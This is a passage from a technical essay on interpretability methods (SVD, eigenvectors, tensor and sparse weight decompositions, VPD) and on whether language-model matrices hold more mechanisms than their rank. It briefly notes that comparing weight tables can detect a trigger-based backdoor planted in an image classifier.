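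Pearce and colleagues start from an output direction that they already consider meaningful, such as the one for the digit 5 in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Combining the layers of B in the proportions of that direction u gives a single matrix Q. Only its symmetric part affects the output, because x_i x_j is the same as x_j x_i, and a symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition:

```
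output along u = xᵀ Q x = λ₁ (v₁·x)² + λ₂ (v₂·x)² + …
```

The eigenvectors v are at right angles to one another, so there can be no more of them than input dimensions. The limit on SVD therefore applies here too, but to each output direction separately.

The four-sided tensor from the section on non-uniqueness shows what this costs. It is also the table B of a bilinear layer with four inputs, four outputs and five hidden units:

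```
output_k = x_k² + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)²
```

One hidden unit squares each input, and the fifth squares their sum. For the first output, Q is

```
[ 2  1  1  1 ]
[ 1  1  1  1 ]
[ 1  1  1  1 ]
[ 1  1  1  1 ]
```

The matrix for this output has non-zero eigenvalues 4.303 and 0.697, with eigenvectors (0.60, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) and (0.80, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35). The hidden units that contribute to the output have input weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which are 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors must be 90 degrees apart, so they can't match both units. The second eigenvector is 37 degrees from the nearer one. Repeating this for all four outputs gives eight eigenvectors for five hidden units, but four of the eight are slightly different versions of the single unit that squares the sum.

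When no output direction is known in advance, Pearce and colleagues flatten B into a matrix with one row per output and apply SVD. The number of components then can't exceed the number of outputs. In the example, SVD gives four components for five hidden units. Three of the four singular values are equal, so SVD doesn't uniquely determine the directions of those three components.

Eigenvectors can still be useful when few of them matter. In one of Pearce and colleagues' networks, each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but a handful were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy. The most important ones looked like pen strokes and had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs.

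They also tested the method on a network with a known rule, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The weights gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target image. A single eigenvector is enough because the formula squares v·x, and (v·x)² is large whether x points along v or against it. The method recovered the rule, but the rule needs only one eigenvector, so the test is far below the limit.

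### Tensor decomposition without the right angles

Canonical polyadic decomposition avoids the limit by writing B as a sum of rank-one terms that need not be at right angles to each other. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* reports that such sums can be unique for up to roughly n²/3 terms when the table has n entries along each side, which is almost 200,000 terms for n = 768. The five hidden units in the example above form such a unique sum.

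Uniqueness can also be a drawback, because the formula for B is already a sum of rank-one terms, one for each hidden unit. If the shortest such sum is unique and has as many terms as the layer has hidden units, the decomposition can only return the hidden units. That is correct in the example, but wrong if a mechanism uses several units together, as in the toy models of the previous section. We would learn something new from a tensor decomposition only if it found a shorter sum or an approximate one.

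The hidden units aren't always unique either. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that layers with different L and R can compute the same function, because only the symmetric part of B matters. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) also notes that computing the smallest number of terms in the sum is NP-hard, and that approximating a table with a fixed number of terms is badly behaved.

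Most work on bilinear networks has taken other approaches. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), which preceded the study by Pearce and colleagues, also uses eigenvectors. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) does use more parts than input dimensions, and each part is a rank-one matrix that multiplies two linear functions of the input. But it decomposes activations, so it has the same drawback as other autoencoders.

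Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the weight tables to compare whole networks instead of splitting them. They trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The change did not show up when they compared outputs on ordinary pictures, but it did when they compared the weight tables. This kind of test could show whether a proposed replacement for a bilinear network computes the same function on every input, but not how to divide that function into mechanisms.

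### Sparse factors of a weight matrix

The last approach returns to splitting the weight matrix itself. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, borrow a technique that Boza and Macko published in 2025 for compressing models. It approximates W by a product of two matrices with few non-zero entries:

```
minimise   average of ‖W h − A B h‖² over sample activations h
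subject to (non-zero entries of A) + (non-zero entries of B) ≤ K
```

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one component, as in NMF, but entries can have either sign. The objective does not limit the number of components to the rank. The algorithm improves one factor at a time, holding the other fixed, by repeatedly solving a least-squares problem and setting all but the largest entries to zero. Using sample activations makes the factorisation most accurate in the directions that the model uses, while a version without data treats all directions equally.

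The pentagon shows why neither a good fit nor sparsity identifies mechanisms. W has nine non-zero entries. Splitting it into its five columns gives A = W and B = I, which needs 9 + 5 = 14 non-zero entries. Splitting it into its two rows gives A = I and B = W, which needs 2 + 9 = 11. Both fits are exact, and the sparser one is the SVD answer, which mixes the features. The objective counts connections in the weights but doesn't measure how many components the network needs on each input.

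To test what their components do in the model, Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For each task, such as choosing the right name or pronoun, they ranked the components by estimated effect, then either kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values, or did the reverse. Their method used less than 1 per cent as much data as transcoders of equal accuracy, and generally needed fewer connections to reach the same task performance.

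This is good evidence that sparse factors give compact descriptions of particular behaviours. Yan and colleagues used exact factorisations with dense factors as a control, and conclude that the advantage comes from the sparse connections, not from factorisation alone. But the test replaces all the unselected components at once, so it is weaker than requiring that any combination of unneeded components can be removed.

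The comparison with VPD is also limited because it uses a modified version of the method. In these single-matrix experiments, VPD with its original objective did not match the model's predictions closely enough for Yan and colleagues to include it in the task comparison. Their modified version reconstructs the output of the replaced matrix instead of the model's final output, so it leaves out the part of VPD that ties components to their effect on the whole network.

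## Do real language models have more mechanisms than their matrices have rank?

A matrix can hold more mechanisms than its rank only if the network tolerates some error in what it reads out. Suppose a matrix Z must turn K input vectors, called keys, into K output vectors, called values. Suppose also that the keys are linearly independent, and so are the values. If the columns of one matrix are the keys and the columns of another are the values, exact recall means

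```
Z · Keys = Values
K = rank(Values) = rank(Z · Keys) ≤ rank(Z)
```

The last step holds because every column of Z · Keys is an output of Z. Exact linear recall of K independent pairs therefore requires a rank of at least K.

Larson (2026), in *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, tested this on small networks that write pairs into a matrix, capping the matrix's rank during training. An answer counted as correct if its cosine similarity with the right value was above 0.9. With four pairs in eight dimensions, almost no answers were correct when the rank was capped at 3, but 97 per cent were correct when it was capped at 4.

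That jump is partly due to the pass mark, a cosine of 0.9. A rank-3 matrix that spreads its error evenly over four orthogonal pairs gives each a cosine of √(3/4) = 0.866, which just fails. With eight pairs and a rank cap of 7, the same calculation gives 0.935, which passes. In the only such run that trained successfully, 99.6 per cent of answers passed, so being one rank short did little harm in a single step. But when Larson applied the matrix 21 times in a row, the errors built up and only 6 per cent passed.

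### How many mechanisms a matrix can hold

A nonlinear step can remove such errors before they build up, as the ReLU does in the pentagon. Larson cites a construction by Nichani and colleagues in which a matrix of rank m in d dimensions stores about md pairs. It works if retrieval only requires picking the best match from a list of possible values. With m and d both 768, md is about 590,000, the number of entries in the matrix.

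A network that applies a threshold to each result has less room, and the room depends on how many mechanisms are active at once. Let W be a sum of K rank-one mechanisms w_c f_cᵀ, where all the read and write directions are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Suppose z of the mechanisms receive their input at full strength. To see whether mechanism j is active, we take the dot product of the output with w_j. It should be 1 if j is active and 0 if not, but the overlaps between directions add noise of typical size

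```
noise = √( z · (2/d + K/d²) )
```

The 2/d term comes from mechanism j's direct overlaps with an active mechanism, on the read side and the write side. The K/d² term comes from all the other mechanisms, each of which responds slightly to the active input and writes slightly along w_j. If a ReLU with a bias of −0.5 follows, only noise above 0.5 causes a false activation. The table gives results for d = 768, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

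| Active at once | Mechanisms stored | Noise | False activations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.110 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 768 | 0.140 | 0.13 |

When one mechanism is active, the matrix can hold more than six times as many mechanisms as its rank, with errors on about one input in 200. When five are active, random directions do worse than 768 orthogonal ones, which would produce no errors. Training can find better directions than random ones, so these figures are not upper limits. The network mentioned earlier, for example, fits 64 circuits exactly into layers of 21 neurons when only one is active.

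The theoretical models of superposition that Bushnaq and colleagues cite rely on the same effect. In theory, a real weight matrix can therefore implement more mechanisms than its rank, but only if few of them are active at once. Whether this happens in trained language models is an empirical question.

### The table of token vectors

A language model's embedding matrix has, by design, more mechanisms than its rank. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up a vector for each token in this matrix. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 50,277 possible tokens and vectors with 768 coordinates, so the matrix's rank is at most 768.

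This table works like W in the toy model, with one column for each token and exactly one active input at each position in the text. Removing all the other columns from the lookup doesn't change the vector for the current token. By the criteria used for the pentagon, the lookup has 50,277 rank-one mechanisms, about 65 times its maximum possible rank of 768, which is also the most components SVD can return.

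This matrix doesn't need a decomposition method, because each mechanism already has its own column. A separate entry for every token also may not be the best description, since related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" may share part of their vectors. The model uses the same matrix again at the end to score every possible next token, which requires all the columns on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues left this matrix out of their decomposition. The matrices inside the network are more interesting cases, because their inputs don't come with one coordinate per feature.

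### What VPD found in a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection. VPD decomposed six weight matrices in each layer. In the attention part, the query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the value and output matrices carry information from those earlier tokens to the current one. In the MLP part, the up matrix feeds 3,072 neurons, and the down matrix turns their activity back into a 768-coordinate vector.

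Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average causal importance is above one millionth, and as needed at a token if its causal importance there is above zero.

| Layer | Subcomponents supplied | In use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

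Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls 10,000 subcomponents "relatively few" for 24 matrices. On average, each matrix has about 416 subcomponents in use, of which 8.5 are needed at any one token.

Many of the subcomponents have recognisable functions. In layer 1, one key subcomponent responds to punctuation, spaces and line breaks, and one value subcomponent responds to "and", "or" and "but". The clearest example is a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens. They are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

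The effect appeared in several attention heads at once. Every query and key subcomponent in this layer spans multiple heads, so decomposing each head separately could make one mechanism look like several.

In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a layer 2 subcomponent that is important where the model predicts emoticons. Changing its write direction made the model more likely to produce the letter "o" there. They call the example cherry-picked, and a standard fine-tuning method with 947 training examples got the same result with fewer side effects. Still, the edit shows that at least some of the subcomponents being counted have a specific effect on the model's output.

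### Which matrices could exceed their rank

Each of the 24 matrices has 768 rows or 768 columns, so none can have a rank above 768, and their ranks can add up to at most 18,432. That is almost twice the 9,972 subcomponents in use, so the total doesn't show that any matrix has more subcomponents than its rank. It doesn't rule this out either, because the subcomponents are spread unevenly across the matrices.

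Subcomponent counts for individual matrices would answer this question. Bushnaq and colleagues' summary table lists only totals for each layer, but they give separate counts for the four attention matrices in layer 1. Subtracting these from the layer's total leaves 462 subcomponents for the two MLP matrices together.

| Matrix | Largest possible rank | Supplied in each layer | In use in layer 1 |
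|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 768 | 512 | 15 |
| Key | 768 | 512 | 48 |
| Value | 768 | 1,024 | 226 |
| Output | 768 | 1,024 | 97 |
| MLP up | 768 | 3,072 | 462 with MLP down |
| MLP down | 768 | 3,584 | 462 with MLP up |

No matrix in layer 1 has more subcomponents in use than its largest possible rank. SVD could return up to 768 components for the query matrix, far too many compared with VPD's 15. Query and key matrices could not have had more than 768 subcomponents in use in any layer, because VPD had only 512 for each.

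The totals for layers 0 and 3 are strong but not conclusive evidence that some matrices have more subcomponents than their rank. If no matrix in layer 0 exceeded its rank, the two MLP matrices could account for at most 1,536 of the layer's 3,709 subcomponents. The attention matrices would then need at least 2,173, compared with 386 in layer 1. In layer 3, they would need at least 1,936 under the same assumption. Both numbers are possible, because the four attention matrices in a layer could have up to 2,560 subcomponents without any exceeding its rank.

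In layer 1, 54 per cent of the subcomponents in use are in the MLP matrices. If the share were the same in layers 0 and 3, their MLP matrices would have about 2,020 and 1,890 subcomponents in use, so at least one MLP matrix in each layer would have more than 768. But layer 1 is a poor guide to the other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect its decomposition is somewhat pathological, partly because its MLP subcomponents interact with each other unusually often.

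The estimate also depends on what counts as being in use. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested different capacities, they counted only subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. By that count, the same decomposition has between 6,500 and 7,000 in use, about a third fewer. If the reduction were the same in every matrix, the estimates for each layer's pair of MLP matrices would fall to about 1,370 in layer 0 and 1,280 in layer 3, so each pair could stay within its combined limit of 1,536. Some MLP matrices plausibly have more subcomponents in use than their rank, but the published totals don't establish this.

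The limit is tighter when SVD is applied to one attention head at a time, as in several of the studies described earlier. Each of the model's six heads has 128 rows of the value matrix, so its part of the matrix has rank at most 128. Layer 1 uses 226 value subcomponents, and their weights appear to be spread over the heads much as those of the query and key subcomponents are. If more than 128 of them do something useful in the same head, they outnumber the rank of that head's part of the matrix, even though they don't outnumber the rank of the whole matrix. However, Bushnaq and colleagues caution that non-zero weights are only weak evidence that a subcomponent does something useful in a head.

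SVD may not find the same parts as VPD even when there are far fewer of them than the rank. Two of the 48 key subcomponents in layer 1 respond to the word "it", and one of them also responds to "there". Both help the model recognise phrases such as "it is", and Bushnaq and colleagues found that their roles largely overlap. VPD can give them overlapping read directions, but SVD has to return directions at right angles.

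### How far to trust the count

These counts are only as reliable as the decomposition's description of the model. The table below shows the next-token prediction loss under different masks, with the remainder component left out. For each loss, Bushnaq and colleagues also give the fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached that loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
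|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents together contain almost everything the model needs. The figure of 205 per token comes from the fourth row, where the loss is 0.23 higher than the original model's. With only those 205 subcomponents, the model gives the correct next token about 21 per cent less probability, on a geometric average. A complete account of the original model's predictions would probably need more than 205.

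Bushnaq and colleagues say that training directly on this loss would give almost perfect results. They avoid doing so because the subcomponents could then imitate the output without capturing more of the original computation. The results under the most damaging masks are therefore the most important.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD's adversary for different numbers of steps and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

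| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that, on average, the masked model gives 2.3 times less probability to the tokens the original would predict. At 25.3, the factor is about 100 billion. The adversary causes this damage mainly by removing parts that VPD labelled unimportant.

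Some of this damage may come from the adversary aligning noise that would otherwise be harmless, as in the earlier example of 100 subcomponents. But in this test the adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, which makes the noise harder to align. Bushnaq and colleagues list the lack of robustness as a limitation and think much better results are possible. In their announcement of VPD, they still call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models that people care about.

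If VPD wrongly labels some parts as unimportant, 205 per token is too low. The number of subcomponents in use could also understate the number of mechanisms, because VPD sometimes merges two unrelated computations into one subcomponent. But it could overstate the number too, because a mechanism of higher rank has to appear as several subcomponents. For example, the model's mechanism for closing brackets involves clusters of related subcomponents. So a matrix with 900 subcomponents in use might have fewer than 768 mechanisms, and one with 500 might have more than 768.

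As reported earlier, the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when VPD had eight times the capacity. This is the most reassuring result, because it means the count is unlikely to simply reflect how many subcomponents the researchers supplied. But all of those runs used the same losses, so an error caused by the losses could appear in every run.

### Small transformers and GPT-2

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to transformers before VPD existed. They first trained a model with two attention layers on a copying task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, the second time at the end, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. One attention head passes information from the special token to the token after it, and a second head uses that information to find the token to copy.

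SPD used one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, one in the value matrix of the first layer, and 11 in the value matrix of the second layer, which has to carry the identity of the copied token. About five of the 11 were active for each token. Different combinations of the 11 appear to be enough to tell the model's 128 possible tokens apart, without a separate mechanism for each token. This is possible because the model only has to give the correct token the highest score, whereas exact linear recall of 128 independent vectors would take a rank of 128.

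Christensen and Smith also compared SPD with SVD, which the toy-model studies had not done. They used a greedy search to build low-rank approximations of the model's matrices from SVD components, then replaced the matrices with these approximations. SPD needed fewer components to match the model's output. SVD had enough components available, so the rank limit can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that SVD computes its directions without using the model's output.

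SPD reproduced the original model's output almost exactly, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably. Christensen and Smith had trained the decomposition to match only the prediction at the last position.

They then applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe the experiment as covering a single layer. They used only two sentences, one saying Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on other facts in a test set of 100. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

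We can't infer from the number 96 how many mechanisms GPT-2 has, because processing two sentences uses only a small part of the knowledge stored in its weights. With so little data, the decomposition could also form its own shortcut in parts of the weights that aren't needed for those sentences. To reduce this risk, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers at a time during training. The experiment suggests that SPD can locate individual facts, but any test of the rank limit needs a much wider range of text.

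### If most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, that researchers had overestimated superposition. The usual evidence for it was polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Cammarata, who had helped propose superposition as the explanation, now thinks most of these cases have a simpler cause, which he calls recursive generalisation, where a neuron learns one concept and then extends to related ones.

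One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another is a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. He now believes it detects a V shape. In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali text also contained "pr" words.

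In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these cases have one main job, often with small offshoots, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

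The essay drew very enthusiastic reactions, though some interpretability researchers were more reserved. A sufficiently broad description can cover almost any set of examples, which is one reason for caution. The V-shape explanation can be tested by showing the neuron V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, but a label such as "a sense of righteousness about a bargain", which resembles one of Cammarata's own, is harder to test. Also, if the network uses an offshoot for a separate purpose, a neuron with one main function can still take part in more than one mechanism.

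SVD would do worse on the MLP matrices if Cammarata is right, because they would have more mechanisms than rank even without superposition. An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the vector it reads has coordinates. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the up matrix has 3,072 rows, one for each neuron, but its rank is at most 768. If each neuron had its own job on its own set of inputs, the matrix would have 3,072 mechanisms, one per row, and SVD could return at most a quarter of them.

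Superposition in the sense used here would remain, because 3,072 read directions in 768 dimensions can't all be at right angles. Cammarata's argument is about whether unrelated concepts share a neuron, so it doesn't rule out overlap between directions in the narrower vectors that pass from layer to layer.

If the older view is right and neurons mix many unrelated features, there could be more than 3,072 mechanisms. The matrix has about 2.4 million entries, so it could have far more linearly independent components than that. SVD would fail in this case too, and there would be no obvious split into rows to use instead.

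The rank limit would stop mattering only if neurons worked together in fewer than 768 groups. VPD's results for layer 1 suggest that they might, because it used at most 462 subcomponents for an up matrix that feeds 3,072 neurons. Most neurons could still have one main function, as long as many neurons share the same one. For example, if ten neurons always respond to the same kind of phrase, each has a clear label, but the network may need only one mechanism for all ten. Audits of single neurons can't detect this because they don't test which groups of weights the network can work without.

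SVD can't return all of this up matrix's mechanisms if the 3,072 neurons form more than 768 groups that the network needs on different inputs. Cammarata's audits suggest that neurons do many distinct jobs, while VPD suggests that they do few, at least in layer 1. But these results come from models of very different sizes, and Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons. His evidence also doesn't apply to query, key, value and output matrices, which don't feed neurons. In the one layer where Bushnaq and colleagues give separate counts for these four matrices, each count is far below the matrix's rank.
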